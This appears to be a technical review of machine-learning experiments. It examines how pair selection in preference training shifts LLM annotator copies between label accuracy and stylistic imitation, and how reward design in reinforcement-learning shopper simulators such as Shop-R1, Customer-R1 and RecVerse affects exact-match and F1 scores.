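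## How looser training pairs shift the balance between labels and style

The CAPO copies in the main results learned from pairs in which the two annotators made the same decision, or nearly the same one on R2. Chen and colleagues also trained copies on looser pairs, whose decisions differ more. These copies were usually easier to recognise, but in some settings they matched fewer of the person's decisions.

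The choice of rejected response matters a great deal in this training. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) paired each user's own text with a random response from the base model. On most tasks and measures, the resulting models did worse than ones built on supervised fine-tuning. CAPO takes its rejected responses from other people, which leaves open how different the two responses should be. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, describe two conflicting approaches in the wider literature, one that maximizes the contrast between responses and one that minimizes it.

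### The pair policies

On VariErr, the strict policy requires both responses in a pair to have the same label. The near-label policy also allows entailment to be paired with neutral, and neutral with contradiction. Removing the restriction adds only pairs of entailment with contradiction. On R2, the policy sets the largest allowed gap between the two scores, at 0, 1, 2 or 3 points or with no limit. Chen and colleagues trimmed each set so that every annotator had the same number of pairs. Training makes a single pass over the pairs and updates the model's weights once per eight pairs.

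| Dataset | Pair policy | Possible pairs, all annotators | Pairs used per annotator | Updates per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr | same label | 1,736 | 425 | 53 |
| | near label | 2,718 | 667 | 83 |
| | no restriction | 2,816 | 685 | 86 |
| R2 | gap of 0 | 992 | 210 | 26 |
| | gap up to 1 | 1,874 | 369 | 46 |
| | gap up to 2 | 2,256 | 454 | 57 |
| | gap up to 3 | 2,426 | 500 | 63 |
| | no restriction | 3,600 | 900 | 113 |

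Each step to a looser policy adds a very different number of pairs. On VariErr, 62% of all possible pairs have the same label and another 35% have neighbouring labels, so near-label and unrestricted training use almost the same data, with totals that differ by 72 pairs. On R2, the annotators tend to either agree closely or disagree a lot. About half of the possible pairs have a gap of 0 or 1, only 15% have a gap of 2 or 3, and a third have a gap of 4 or more, so nearly all the strong disagreements are added at the last step.

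Almost half of the possible pairs with a gap of 0 or 1 have different scores, so the main R2 copies already had some direct training on decisions, unlike the main VariErr copies.

### What a pair can change

The copies write the label first and the explanation second. The log-probability of a whole response to an item $x$, with label $y$ and explanation $e$, is therefore a sum:

$$\log\pi(y,e|x)=\log\pi(y|x)+\log\pi(e|x,y)$$

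Write $\delta$ for the change in a log-probability since fine-tuning, so that $\delta(y)=\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, and similarly for the explanation. The bracket in the preference loss then splits into a label part and an explanation part:

$$\big[\delta(y_c)-\delta(y_r)\big]+\big[\delta(e_c|y_c)-\delta(e_r|y_r)\big]$$

When both labels are neutral, the label part is zero whatever the weights are. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that all tokens before the first difference between two responses cancel out of the update. When the labels differ, the label part equals the change in the log-odds of the chosen label against the rejected one. Training can then lower the loss by changing the label, the explanation or both.

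Take a target annotator who chooses neutral on 20 items where a second annotator chooses entailment, and entailment on 8 items where the second annotator chooses neutral. To isolate the labels, ignore the explanations and suppose the model cannot tell these items apart, so that training changes the log-odds of neutral against entailment by the same amount $s$ on all of them. The loss is

$$L(s)=-20\log\sigma(\beta s)-8\log\sigma(-\beta s)$$

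At the start, $s$ is 0 and the slope is $-(20-8)\beta/2$, or −0.6 with CAPO's $\beta$ of 0.1, so raising the odds of neutral lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta s)=20/28$, which gives $s=\log(20/8)/\beta\approx 9.2$. At that point, the odds of neutral have grown by a factor of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500.

Fine-tuning would have stopped much earlier. Suppose the two annotators also agree on neutral for 100 items and on entailment for 60. The target annotator has now chosen neutral 120 times and entailment 68 times, and the fine-tuning loss is lowest when the copy outputs neutral at the same rate, 64%. The 160 agreements help keep the copy at that rate. In preference training, those 160 pairs have identical labels, so they add nothing to the label part. Only the 28 disagreements affect it, and they keep raising the odds of neutral even if the copy already matches the target annotator's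 frequencies.

Won and colleagues' mathematics gives a general version of this. They work out which distribution the rejected responses should come from if the chosen ones come from the reference model, as they roughly do after fine-tuning on the same person. Rearranging their formula gives the model at which preference training ends up, where $\pi_{\mathrm{rej}}$ is the source of the rejected responses:

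$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{rej}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10. If the target annotator chooses neutral 60% of the time and entailment 40%, while the others choose each half the time, the odds of neutral rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹¹, and the copy would output neutral 99% of the time. The same formula applies to writing habits, which differ within pairs under every policy. The copy keeps the person's frequencies only if the other annotators share them.

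CAPO stops far short of this endpoint, making between 26 and 113 updates at one twentieth of the fine-tuning learning rate. The formula therefore indicates the direction in which the labels should move, but gives little indication of how far. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about direction by a different argument: unlike fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation does not minimise the KL divergence from the data to the model, and it makes models overconfident in the preferred outputs.

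### Why accuracy might fall, and how to find out

Chen and colleagues warn that looser pairs can introduce "label or score confounds", but they did not test whether the labels overshoot. The idea that labels overshoot is an inference from the loss, and there are reasons to doubt it.

The example assumed that the model could not tell the items apart. If the 20 items have something in common, such as an added detail in the second sentence, the model could learn to label that kind of item neutral and become more accurate. The gain is limited because fine-tuning had already used all of the target person's labels. Loose pairs add only the other annotators' labels and put more weight on the items where people disagree.

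The label is also a small part of each response. In the two information-extraction datasets that Fodeh and colleagues studied, only about 20% and 13% of the output tokens determined whether an answer was correct, and much of the update in ordinary preference optimisation went to the other tokens. A VariErr label is one word, followed by a sentence, so even a loose pair may mostly train the wording.

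Accuracy could also fall without any overshoot. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that preference training can move probability to tokens unrelated or opposite in meaning to the chosen one, even when each response is a single token. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), training made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but also raised the probability of the response that the fine-tuned model already favoured. If the target person labels an item neutral and the other annotator labels it entailment, a copy that leaned towards contradiction could lean further that way after training.

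A third possibility is that the labels move towards the person's frequencies. The copies probably overuse neutral, the most common label, because of how they choose tokens. Loose pairs counteract this for an annotator who says neutral less often than the others do. Correcting the frequencies would lower the number of matches, as in the example of the person who says yes 70% of the time.

Counting the labels would help to separate these explanations. For each policy and annotator, a researcher would compare how often the copy and the person use each label, and cross-tabulate their labels item by item. Annotator 2 uses neutral more than anyone else on VariErr, and annotator 3 uses contradiction the most. If overshooting is the cause, loose training should make annotator 2's copy use neutral even more often than annotator 2 does, and annotator 3's copy use contradiction even more often than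 annotator 3 does. If loose training is instead correcting an earlier lean, the copies' label frequencies should approach those of the annotators. Errors scattered over labels that neither annotator chose would suggest displaced probability. MaiNLP says its public repository contains the study's outputs. If these cover every policy, the test needs no new training.

Labels can still change when both responses in a pair must have the same label. The same weights produce the label and the explanation, so an update that makes one explanation more likely can also change the label. Because identical labels cancel in the loss, the loss does not correct this drift. *GAW-PO* (2026) measures such interactions by comparing the gradients of rejected tokens with those of chosen responses. It also notes that the chosen response is particularly prone to losing probability when the two responses differ in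 only a few tokens. The effect under the strict policy seems to be small. On VariErr, Qwen's copies lost four judgments and Llama's lost none, though other saved versions of Llama's strict copies lost two.

### Results on VariErr

The last column compares the policies for one model on decision accuracy and ImiScore alone.

| Model | Pair policy | Label accuracy | ImiScore | Feature KL | Judge | Position |
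|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | same label | 62.7% | 0.888 | 0.081 | 32.8% | on the frontier |
| | near label | 58.0% | 0.940 | 0.068 | 30.2% | on the frontier |
| | no restriction | 57.5% | 0.955 | 0.064 | 34.3% | on the frontier |
| Llama-3.2-3B | same label | 51.2% | 0.964 | 0.121 | 29.7% | no restriction dominates it |
| | near label | 50.0% | 1.006 | 0.149 | 29.7% | no restriction dominates it |
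| | no restriction | 51.7% | 1.008 | 0.102 | 31.0% | on the frontier |

For Qwen, moving from the strict policy to no restriction raises ImiScore by 0.067 and lowers label accuracy by 5.2 points, or 21 of the 400 judgments. The near-label policy already loses 19 of those 21 correct judgments. It uses nearly the same pairs as the unrestricted policy, so the two are close to being repeat runs of one experiment. Both runs lost about 20 correct judgments, which makes chance in a single training run a less likely explanation for the drop.

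A slight shift in Qwen's labels would probably not cause such a loss. The first labels to change would be those where the model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and if its probabilities are roughly right, either answer is about equally likely to match the person's. A net loss of 20 judgments requires either a considerable shift or changes on items where there was good reason for the model's earlier answer.

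Feature KL falls from 0.081 to 0.064 as the pairs get looser, so the frequencies of Qwen's writing habits move closer to the annotators'. This is hard to reconcile with overshooting, because many of these habits go with particular labels. An explanation for "neutral" is likely to contain "not", for example, so a copy that greatly overused neutral should also have overused negation. The copy seems instead to become more similar to the person overall while getting more individual cases wrong. But Feature KL averages over twenty features, so an overshoot in a few could go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues suggest computing it separately for items with the same human label, which would show whether the style of the explanations changed or whether they differ only because the labels changed.

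Llama shows no such trade-off. Its unrestricted copies have the best label accuracy, ImiScore, Feature KL and judge accuracy of the three policies. Their lead in accuracy is tiny, at two judgments over the strict policy and seven over near-label. Since the near-label and unrestricted policies train on almost the same pairs, the seven-judgment gap roughly indicates how much results vary from run to run. It is safer to conclude that looser pairs left Llama's accuracy about the same than that they improved it.

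Llama may have had less accuracy to lose. Its copies match between 50% and 52% of labels under every policy, about what they would get by always answering "neutral". If they already give each person's most common label on nearly every item, pushing them further toward that label changes few answers. Qwen's copies start at 63%, so their answers must depend more on the individual item, and that dependence can be lost. Checking the same tables of labels would test this explanation.

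Part of the rise in ImiScore may come from the labels, since the classifier's input includes them along with the explanations. The same shift in labels could then both raise ImiScore and lower accuracy. Scoring the explanations without their labels would measure style more cleanly.

### Results on R2

| Model | Largest score gap | Exact accuracy | Average miss | ImiScore | Feature KL | Judge | Position |
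|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 46.3% | 1.482 | 0.967 | 0.156 | 53.5% | on the frontier |
| | 1 | 45.5% | 1.490 | 0.973 | 0.112 | 56.0% | on the frontier |
| | 2 | 45.0% | 1.490 | 0.983 | 0.112 | 51.7% | gap of 3 dominates it |
| | 3 | 45.3% | 1.488 | 0.988 | 0.113 | 53.2% | on the frontier |
| | no limit | 44.8% | 1.532 | 1.002 | 0.151 | 54.5% | on the frontier |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 45.0% | 1.542 | 0.985 | 0.136 | 50.2% | gap of 1 dominates it |
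| | 1 | 46.0% | 1.470 | 0.995 | 0.187 | 53.0% | on the frontier |
| | 2 | 44.8% | 1.470 | 1.001 | 0.153 | 53.0% | on the frontier |
| | 3 | 43.8% | 1.480 | 1.000 | 0.150 | 52.7% | gap of 2 dominates it |
| | no limit | 41.5% | 1.790 | 1.006 | 0.149 | 52.0% | on the frontier |

Qwen's frontier contains four of the five policies, but accuracy varies by only six judgments out of 400 along it, while ImiScore rises from 0.967 to 1.002. Because the loss in accuracy is so small, Qwen's results on R2 are weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and imitation.

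With Llama, loosening the policy from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 improves both scores. The strict policy has only 210 pairs per annotator, which may explain its weaker result. Accuracy then falls with each further loosening. The unrestricted copies match 18 fewer scores than the copies trained with a gap of 1, and their average miss is 0.32 points larger. Most of that increase comes at the last step, which adds the pairs with gaps of 4 or more.

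The last step adds about 124 points of error across the 400 judgments but reduces exact matches by only nine, so some scores must have moved a long way. That would fit with overshooting, because annotator 1 gives mostly low scores and annotator 2 mostly high ones, so pairs between them favour opposite ends of the scale. The preference loss also treats scores as text, so it doesn't account for the size of a miss. But the published averages do not show which annotators' copies moved, or in which direction.

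Llama's unrestricted copies are on the R2 frontier only because of their ImiScore of 1.006, and a score above 1 indicates exaggeration. If every score above 1 counts as 1, the gap-of-2 policy dominates both the gap of 3 and no restriction, and Llama's frontier shrinks to the gaps of 1 and 2. The other three frontiers stay the same. Someone training a copy of an R2 annotator with Llama would then have no reason to remove the limit.

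### The judge and the classifier part ways

The four sets of results contain twelve steps from one policy to the next looser one. ImiScore rises in eleven of them and decision accuracy falls in nine, often by only a few judgments. The language-model judge's accuracy shows no comparable trend. It rises in six steps, falls in four and stays the same in two. For Qwen on VariErr, it falls and then rises, while ImiScore rises throughout. For Llama on R2, it is highest at gaps of 1 and 2.

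One reason may be that the judge and the classifier reward different things. The judge is instructed to consider whether the labels agree, along with meaning, reasoning and wording, so a copy with a very recognisable style but the wrong label can lose credit. The judge also sees only one response at a time, which makes it hard to notice a change in how often a habit appears.

The judge's results are also noisy. Chen and colleagues list two versions of Qwen's R2 copies whose accuracy, average miss, ROUGE-L, Feature KL and ImiScore are all identical to three decimal places. They are almost certainly the same copies, yet the judge identified the target in 56.0% of cases for one and 53.0% for the other. That three-point gap is as large as most of the differences between policies. It also makes CAPO's largest gain in the main results less certain, because CAPO's improvement over fine-tuning in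 the judge's results for Qwen on R2 is 4.8 points with one figure and 1.8 with the other.

The judge's results therefore don't show whether looser pairs improve the likeness. The ablations show only that looser training makes groups of outputs easier for this classifier to attribute, and that the classifier can use the labels.

### More pairs also mean more training

Every looser policy also supplies more pairs. From the strictest policy to the loosest, the total rises from 1,700 to 2,740 on VariErr and from 840 to 3,600 on R2. Since training always makes one pass, the loosest policy gives each copy about 1.6 times as many updates as the strictest on VariErr and 4.3 times as many on R2. Any effect in the tables could come from the looser pairs, the extra training, or both.

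Extra pairs can improve a model even when the rule for making them stays the same. Fodeh and colleagues varied the number of rejected outputs for each input. Going from one to three raised the average F1 score, a measure of extraction accuracy, by 3.1 points on one dataset and about half a point on the other. These results do not carry over directly to copies of annotators, but they show that the number of pairs should not be ignored.

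In the CAPO results for strict training on VariErr, the version of Llama's copies that Chen and colleagues selected has an ImiScore of 0.964, while the last version has 0.988. The last version must have had more training, but on pairs made by the same rule. Going from the strict policy to no restriction raised Llama's ImiScore by 0.044, so more training on strict pairs can produce more than half of that gain. The extra training lowered accuracy by two judgments.

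Extra training is a less convincing explanation for Qwen's lost accuracy on VariErr. The selected strict copies appear to be the last version already, and 53 strict updates had lowered accuracy by only four judgments. Another 30 or so updates would have to lower it by about 19 more to match the near-label result. That could happen if many labels were close to changing, but the difference in the pairs seems a likelier cause.

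To separate the two effects, a researcher could cut every policy's data to the size of the strict set, which is 425 pairs per annotator on VariErr and 210 on R2, or repeat the strict pairs until the number of updates matches. Saved versions of the model would also allow a comparison without further training. CAPO saves the model every ten updates, so a strict run and a loose run can be compared at the fiftieth update, after 400 pairs each. If the learning rate falls during each run, the comparison would still be slightly uneven, because the fiftieth update is close to the end of the strict run but little more than halfway through the loose one.

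### Which saved version to report

A CAPO run produces several saved versions, and the rule for choosing among them can also affect the balance. For their main results, Chen and colleagues used a classifier to choose the version. They compared that version with the one that had the lowest preference loss on the development items and with the last one saved. For this comparison, they used the same-label policy on VariErr and a gap of 1 on R2.

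| Dataset and model | Version | Decision accuracy | ImiScore | Feature KL | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr, Qwen | classifier's choice | 62.7% | 0.888 | 0.081 | 32.8% |
| | lowest loss | 62.5% | 0.902 | 0.066 | 31.2% |
| | last | 62.7% | 0.888 | 0.081 | 32.0% |
| VariErr, Llama | classifier's choice | 51.2% | 0.964 | 0.121 | 29.7% |
| | lowest loss | 50.7% | 0.989 | 0.098 | 27.3% |
| | last | 50.7% | 0.988 | 0.113 | 29.2% |
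| R2, Qwen | classifier's choice | 45.5% | 0.973 | 0.112 | 56.0% |
| | lowest loss | 45.3% | 0.976 | 0.134 | 52.0% |
| | last | 45.5% | 0.973 | 0.112 | 53.0% |
| R2, Llama | classifier's choice | 46.0% | 0.995 | 0.187 | 53.0% |
| | lowest loss | 46.5% | 0.991 | 0.149 | 52.0% |
| | last | 46.0% | 0.995 | 0.187 | 52.7% |

The selection rule does not explain CAPO's gains over fine-tuning. Choosing versions with one classifier could inflate the score that a similar classifier gives them later, but in three of the four settings in the table, the version with the lowest loss has a higher ImiScore than the classifier's choice. On VariErr, the lowest-loss version also has a lower Feature KL with both models, though it gets one or two fewer judgments right.

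Chen and colleagues argue instead that the versions selected with the classifier also score well with the judge, which played no part in the selection. Those versions do have the highest judge accuracy in all four settings. But in three of the four, the last version is apparently the same set of copies as the selected one, so its lower accuracy reflects only the judge's inconsistency. The selected versions lead the lowest-loss versions by 1.0 to 4.0 points, and noise of up to 3 points could account for most of that lead.

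The selection rule still affects comparisons between pair policies, because it picks saved versions by recognisability alone. If a loose run passed through a version that was more accurate but slightly less recognisable, the policy tables would not include it. Longer runs also have more saved versions to choose from. Plotting every saved version of every run by accuracy and ImiScore would show whether a loose run passes through the same combinations as a strict one and just continues further.

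### How much of a frontier there is

Chen and colleagues conclude that CAPO "moves models along an accuracy–imitation frontier" and does not improve every metric at once. The second claim is clearly right. The first fits Qwen on VariErr well, where each gain in ImiScore, from fine-tuning through to unrestricted pairs, comes with a loss of accuracy. In the other three settings, the main version of CAPO slightly improves on fine-tuning without lowering either accuracy or ImiScore, so it moves the frontier outward instead of moving models along it.

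With further loosening, Llama loses no accuracy on VariErr. Qwen on R2 ends with one fewer correct judgment than with fine-tuning, while its ImiScore rises from 0.936 to 1.002. Llama on R2 ends with 14 fewer correct judgments than with fine-tuning, but its last steps add only exaggeration. Because those steps add nothing of value, this is better described as overtraining than as a frontier between accuracy and imitation.

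The case for a general trade-off therefore rests mainly on one model and one dataset with four annotators. Even there, the strict policy may not be the best way to keep accuracy while improving the likeness. Some same-label explanations are nearly identical. For example, two annotators both objected that the preprint item gives no maximum price. Rejecting one of these explanations penalises something the target person could easily have written. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing rejected explanations that have the same label but are at an intermediate distance from the target person's in embedding space. This would strengthen the contrast in style, and the label terms would still cancel. If Qwen's ImiScore on VariErr then rose towards 0.955 with accuracy still near 63%, the trade-off in the table would be a product of how the pairs were made.

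## Copying online shoppers

A copy of a shopper mostly produces clicks, searches and exits, rather than the labels and sentences that a copy of an annotator produces. These actions leave little room for a personal writing style, so researchers mainly score the copy on what it does. Its accuracy and imitation scores can still differ, because shoppers do some things far more often than others.

### Scoring the next action

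The usual task is to predict a shopper's next action, often with a short reason. The model receives the pages the shopper has seen in the session, the actions so far and sometimes a profile. The main actions are clicking, typing a search and leaving the site.

*Exact match* counts a prediction as correct only if every part of it is right. For a click, the model has to name the right button or product among hundreds or thousands on the page. For a search, *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) requires the shopper's exact words, while *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accepts text with a similar meaning. *Action-type accuracy* measures only how often the model predicts the right type of action, which can be a click, a search or an exit.

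For each type of action, the F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the model's predictions of that type that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the shopper's actions of that type that the model predicts correctly. *Macro F1* averages the scores of all types with equal weight, so rare types count as much as common ones, while *weighted F1* gives more weight to common types. *Session-outcome F1* applies the same calculation to whether the shopper ends the session by buying or leaving.

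Suppose 1,000 actions include 862 clicks, 102 searches and 36 exits, roughly the proportions in one public dataset. A model that always predicts a click has a type accuracy of 86.2%. Its F1 is 93% for clicks and zero for the other two types, so its macro F1, the average of the three, is 31%. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) reports macro F1 alongside accuracy for this reason. Now suppose the model predicts 60 exits, of which 24 are correct and 36 are actually clicks, and still predicts a click for everything else. Its accuracy falls to 85.0%, while its macro F1 rises to 47%. Both scores measure decisions, but they move in opposite directions here because some actions are much more common than others (class imbalance).

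### Shop-R1 and the easy exit

Zhang and colleagues trained Shop-R1 on sessions from a large shopping site, without any information about who the shoppers were. It therefore imitates shoppers in general rather than one person, but it shows how a reward can favour one kind of action. The test set contains 690 clicks, 677 searches and 512 exits. An exit has no details to get wrong, so a model that always predicted an exit would score 27.2% on exact match.

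Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the shoppers' actions and on reasons for them written by another language model. Reinforcement learning came next. The model makes several attempts at the same prediction, a reward scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The last three columns of this table convert the published percentages into numbers of correct predictions.

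| Training of the 3B model | Exact match | Type accuracy | Type F1 | Clicks | Searches | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.76% | 22.25% | 24.52% | 34 | 26 | 255 |
| SFT, then right-or-wrong reward | 16.55% | 23.74% | 28.07% | 56 | 22 | 233 |
| SFT, then graded reward | 27.72% | 36.40% | 31.28% | 51 | 51 | 419 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's exact match fell slightly while its type F1 rose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model became better at guessing the type of action but slightly worse at reproducing long text such as button names. That conclusion doesn't seem to hold for clicks, because the model got 22 more of them exactly right. It got 22 fewer exits and 4 fewer searches exactly right, for a net drop of four cases out of 1,879. The main change was in the balance between leaving and clicking.

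The graded reward that produced Shop-R1 has several parts:

- An answer earns 0.5 if a program can read it.
- The correct type of action earns 0.3.
- A click earns 0.2 for naming a target. A search earns 0.1 for naming a search box and 0.1 for including text.
- The predicted button name or search text earns its ROUGE-L overlap with the real one, multiplied by 1,000, if the overlap passes a threshold such as 0.75. The name of the search box earns up to another 0.1.
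- A small bonus rewards confidence in the written reason. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, so it needs no record of the shopper's real reasons.
- A small KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Leaving aside the last two parts, a correct exit earns 0.8 and a perfect click earns 1,001. The large factor is meant to stop the model from leaving everywhere to collect easy rewards. But the training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), rescales the rewards within each group of attempts:

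$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose the shopper clicked a button, and the model's four attempts are one perfect click, two clicks on wrong buttons and an exit. The perfect click gets an advantage $A$ of 1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each, so a wrong click does no better than leaving. The credit for choosing the right type of action matters only when no attempt is a click on the right button. On a page where the shopper left, a single correct exit among four attempts also gets 1.73, so one perfect click doesn't outweigh a thousand exits in training.

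Most of Shop-R1's improvement over SFT alone came from exits, which accounted for 164 of the 206 additional correct predictions. On clicks and searches together, exact match rose from 4.4% to 7.5%, which is a real gain but much smaller than the headline gain.

Exact match barely distinguishes Shop-R1 from a model that always predicts an exit. When Zhang and colleagues removed the factor of 1,000, exact match was 27.83%, slightly above the full system, while type F1 fell to 11.70%. They found that this model mostly predicted exits. Always predicting an exit would give a weighted F1 of 11.7% and a macro F1 of 14.3%, so the paper's F1 is probably weighted. The paper's smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reached an exact match of 27.72% by predicting 97% of the exits correctly and getting almost everything else wrong.

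### Customer-R1 adds the person

Customer-R1, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), uses one model for all shoppers and tailors its predictions to each shopper by including a profile in the prompt. The profile describes the shopper's demographics, personality and shopping preferences, and is drawn from surveys and interviews. The data come from OPeRA, a public dataset of real shopping sessions, and cover 49 shoppers and 5,856 actions, of which 86.3% are clicks.

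The model earns a reward for an action only if it exactly matches the shopper's, and the reward is weighted by difficulty. A correct search earns 2,000, most kinds of click earn 1,000, and choosing a product option earns 10. Exiting, clicking on reviews, or clicking the search button earns 1. The model earns a further reward for a readable answer. When reinforcement learning follows SFT, the model loses 1 for a wrong click.

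| Training | Exact match | Type macro F1 | Detailed type accuracy | Session-outcome F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.32% | 33.43% | 25.72% | 41.11% |
| reinforcement learning only | 24.72% | 31.17% | 39.58% | 40.51% |
| SFT only | 35.14% | 72.66% | 56.43% | 66.29% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 39.58% | 78.50% | 61.20% | 79.45% |

(Detailed type accuracy also separates kinds of click, such as reading reviews or filtering results.)

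Reinforcement learning alone more than tripled exact match but slightly lowered both F1 scores. The test data contain 786 clicks, 76 searches and 40 exits. The model predicted 831 clicks, four searches and no exits, and its other 67 answers fit none of these types. Predicting a click every time would give a macro F1 of 31.0%, almost the same as the model's 31.17%.

This is probably because GRPO can strengthen an action only if that action appears among the model's attempts, and if every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. A model that almost never tries leaving therefore gets almost no chance to learn when to leave. SFT first gives the rare actions some probability, and reinforcement learning can then refine the choice among them. Combining the two gave the best result on every metric, with about 40 more exact matches out of 902 than SFT alone.

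### Why no trade-off appeared

All four of Wang and colleagues' metrics compare individual predictions with what the shopper did. They weight the decisions differently, but an exact match also gets the action type right, so improving one metric tends to improve the others. None measures recognisability or compares how often the copy and the shopper take each action. Wang and colleagues do plot the action frequencies, which look more balanced after SFT and reinforcement learning than after reinforcement learning alone, but the main table has no frequency score, so it could not show whether the frequency match got worse.

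The models also had a lot of room to improve, and the profile supplied relevant information. Removing it from the final system lowered exact match by only 1.8 points but macro F1 by 11.8 and session-outcome F1 by 19.7, so it mainly helped with rare actions and with deciding whether to buy. Giving the model another shopper's profile lowered exact match to 28.94%. The profile's effect resembles the earlier yes-or-no example, in which one more relevant fact moved the whole frontier outward. But if the same shoppers appear in the training and test data, the profile could also let the model recognize them and recall their habits.

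The joint improvement may be fragile. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retrained Customer-R1 as a baseline for its own simulator. On ShopCART, the sessions behind Shop-R1, the retrained model had a higher exact match than SFT (28.02% against 20.83%) but a much lower macro F1 (15.11% against 40.62%). Its F1 was 94.85% for exits and zero for purchases. A model that always left would earn similar overall scores on Shop-R1's test set, so the retrained model had probably learned to do little besides leave. On OPeRA it did worse than SFT on both scores. Its actions resembled the right person's at least as closely when the profiles were shuffled among shoppers.

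These results show that the same method can produce a trade-off when training fails to preserve the rare actions. They don't refute the original experiment, because they come from a team testing a competitor to its own method, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings.

Hou and colleagues also found a conflict after SFT alone. On OPeRA, SFT raised exact match from 6.10% to 29.38% but lowered F1 for purchases from 67.31 to 20.69. The starting F1 is weak evidence of skill, because two different prompted methods scored exactly 67.31, which is what always predicting a purchase would give if 51% of the scored endings were purchases. But 20.69 is far below that score, so the trained model had become poor at predicting purchases.

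Predicting single actions is also easier than producing a whole session. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang et al., 2026) tests simulators on both. In a replay, the model sees the real shopper's page at every step, whatever it predicted before. In a rollout, its own actions determine the next page, so mistakes can accumulate. Customer-R1 predicted the next action correctly 31.1% of the time, against 16.8% for SimUSER, another language-model simulator. In rollouts, however, SimUSER's sessions ended much more like real ones. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from real endings, a symmetric relative of KL that is always finite, was 0.066, compared with 0.281 for Customer-R1. Customer-R1's average session length was closer to the real one.

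The difference between replay and rollout matters if a shop wants to test a change before introducing it. Zhao and colleagues compared simulators with a real experiment on two ways of ranking products. Customer-R1 reproduced 19% of the measured effect on clicks, while Zhao and colleagues' own simulator, which trains on its own outputs with guidance about the whole session, reproduced 71%. Its next-action accuracy was only about one point higher than Customer-R1's.

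### Rewarding the session and the choice separately

Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, put frequencies and choices into separate rewards. Their simulator, RecVerse, sees screenshots of a shopping app and keeps notes on the session and the shopper's preferences. After imitation training, it plays through whole sessions, $\tau$, which the reward compares with a real shopper's session, $\tau^*$:

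$$R=R_{\text{macro}}+\lambda R_{\text{micro}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

The first term compares how many times the copy and the shopper performed each action $a$ on products, such as clicking or buying:

$$R_{\text{macro}}=-\sum_a\frac{|N_a(\tau)-N_a(\tau^*)|}{N_a(\tau^*)+0.1}$$

If the shopper clicked four times and the copy clicked six times, the penalty is 2/4.1, or about 0.49. If the shopper bought nothing and the copy bought one item, the penalty is 1/0.1, or 10.

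The second term rewards choosing the right sort of product:

$$R_{\text{micro}}=\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)$$

This sum covers every action the copy takes on a product. The score $r(a)$ is the fraction of three category levels that the product shares with the closest product in the real session. If the shopper chose sandals and the copy chose trainers, both might fall under clothing and then shoes, which would give a score of 2/3. The weight $w(a)$ is 1 for a click, 5 for opening details or adding to the cart, and 10 for a purchase. The format term rewards valid output.

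The weight $\lambda$ determines which reward dominates. In the table below, length error is the difference from the real average of 13.47 steps, item F1 measures overlap in the exact products chosen, and category overlap also counts similar ones. The last column is based only on these three scores.

| Training | Length error | Item F1 | Category overlap | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 1.82 | 5.27% | 30.00% | λ = 100 dominates it |
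| λ = 1 | 0.26 | 3.65% | 27.97% | on the frontier |
| λ = 10 | 2.42 | 4.80% | 28.65% | λ = 100 dominates it |
| λ = 100 | 1.63 | 5.31% | 30.89% | on the frontier |
| λ = 1,000 | 2.78 | 7.19% | 32.64% | on the frontier |

With $\lambda=1$, sessions had almost exactly the right average length, but the copy chose products less accurately than after imitation alone. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, it chose products most accurately but had the largest error in session length. These two settings show a clear trade-off between product accuracy and session length, though $\lambda=100$ slightly improved on imitation alone in all three scores.

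The formulas help explain the result at $\lambda=1{,}000$. One more click on a product in exactly the right category adds 1,000 to the reward, while the penalty for an extra action is never more than about 10, so the frequency term can do little except separate sessions whose choices score equally well. Even so, the copy's click rate moved closer to that of real shoppers, who clicked on 9.1% of the products they saw. It rose from 5.7% after imitation to 7.8%. The copy's rate of adding clicked products to the cart rose from 14.1% to 20.0%, overshooting the real rate of 15.9%.

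Removing the product-choice reward hurt item and category scores the most. Removing the frequency reward hurt them less but removed the restraint on unrealistic behaviour. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only exact products, item F1 was 4.90%, lower than the 7.19% with category matching, even though the stricter reward targeted that score. Exact matches are so rare that most attempts receive no reward, whereas partial credit for similar products gives the model something to learn from.

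A simulator can also achieve high overlap by clicking too much. Agent4Rec, a prompted simulator, had an item F1 of 10.72%, well above RecVerse's, but clicked on 23.4% of the products it saw. Tang and colleagues attribute its score to this overactivity. Overactivity may not fully explain the score, because Agent4Rec also had higher precision than RecVerse (9.4% against 7.4%), and clicking more freely would normally lower precision.

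Class imbalance is a problem even before reinforcement learning starts. Scrolling is so common that a model trained on the raw data may do little else, so Tang and colleagues sample each type of action in proportion to its count raised to the power 0.3. This reduces a ratio of nine to one to about two to one. The model gets more examples of rare actions, but the action frequencies in its training data no longer match those of any shopper.

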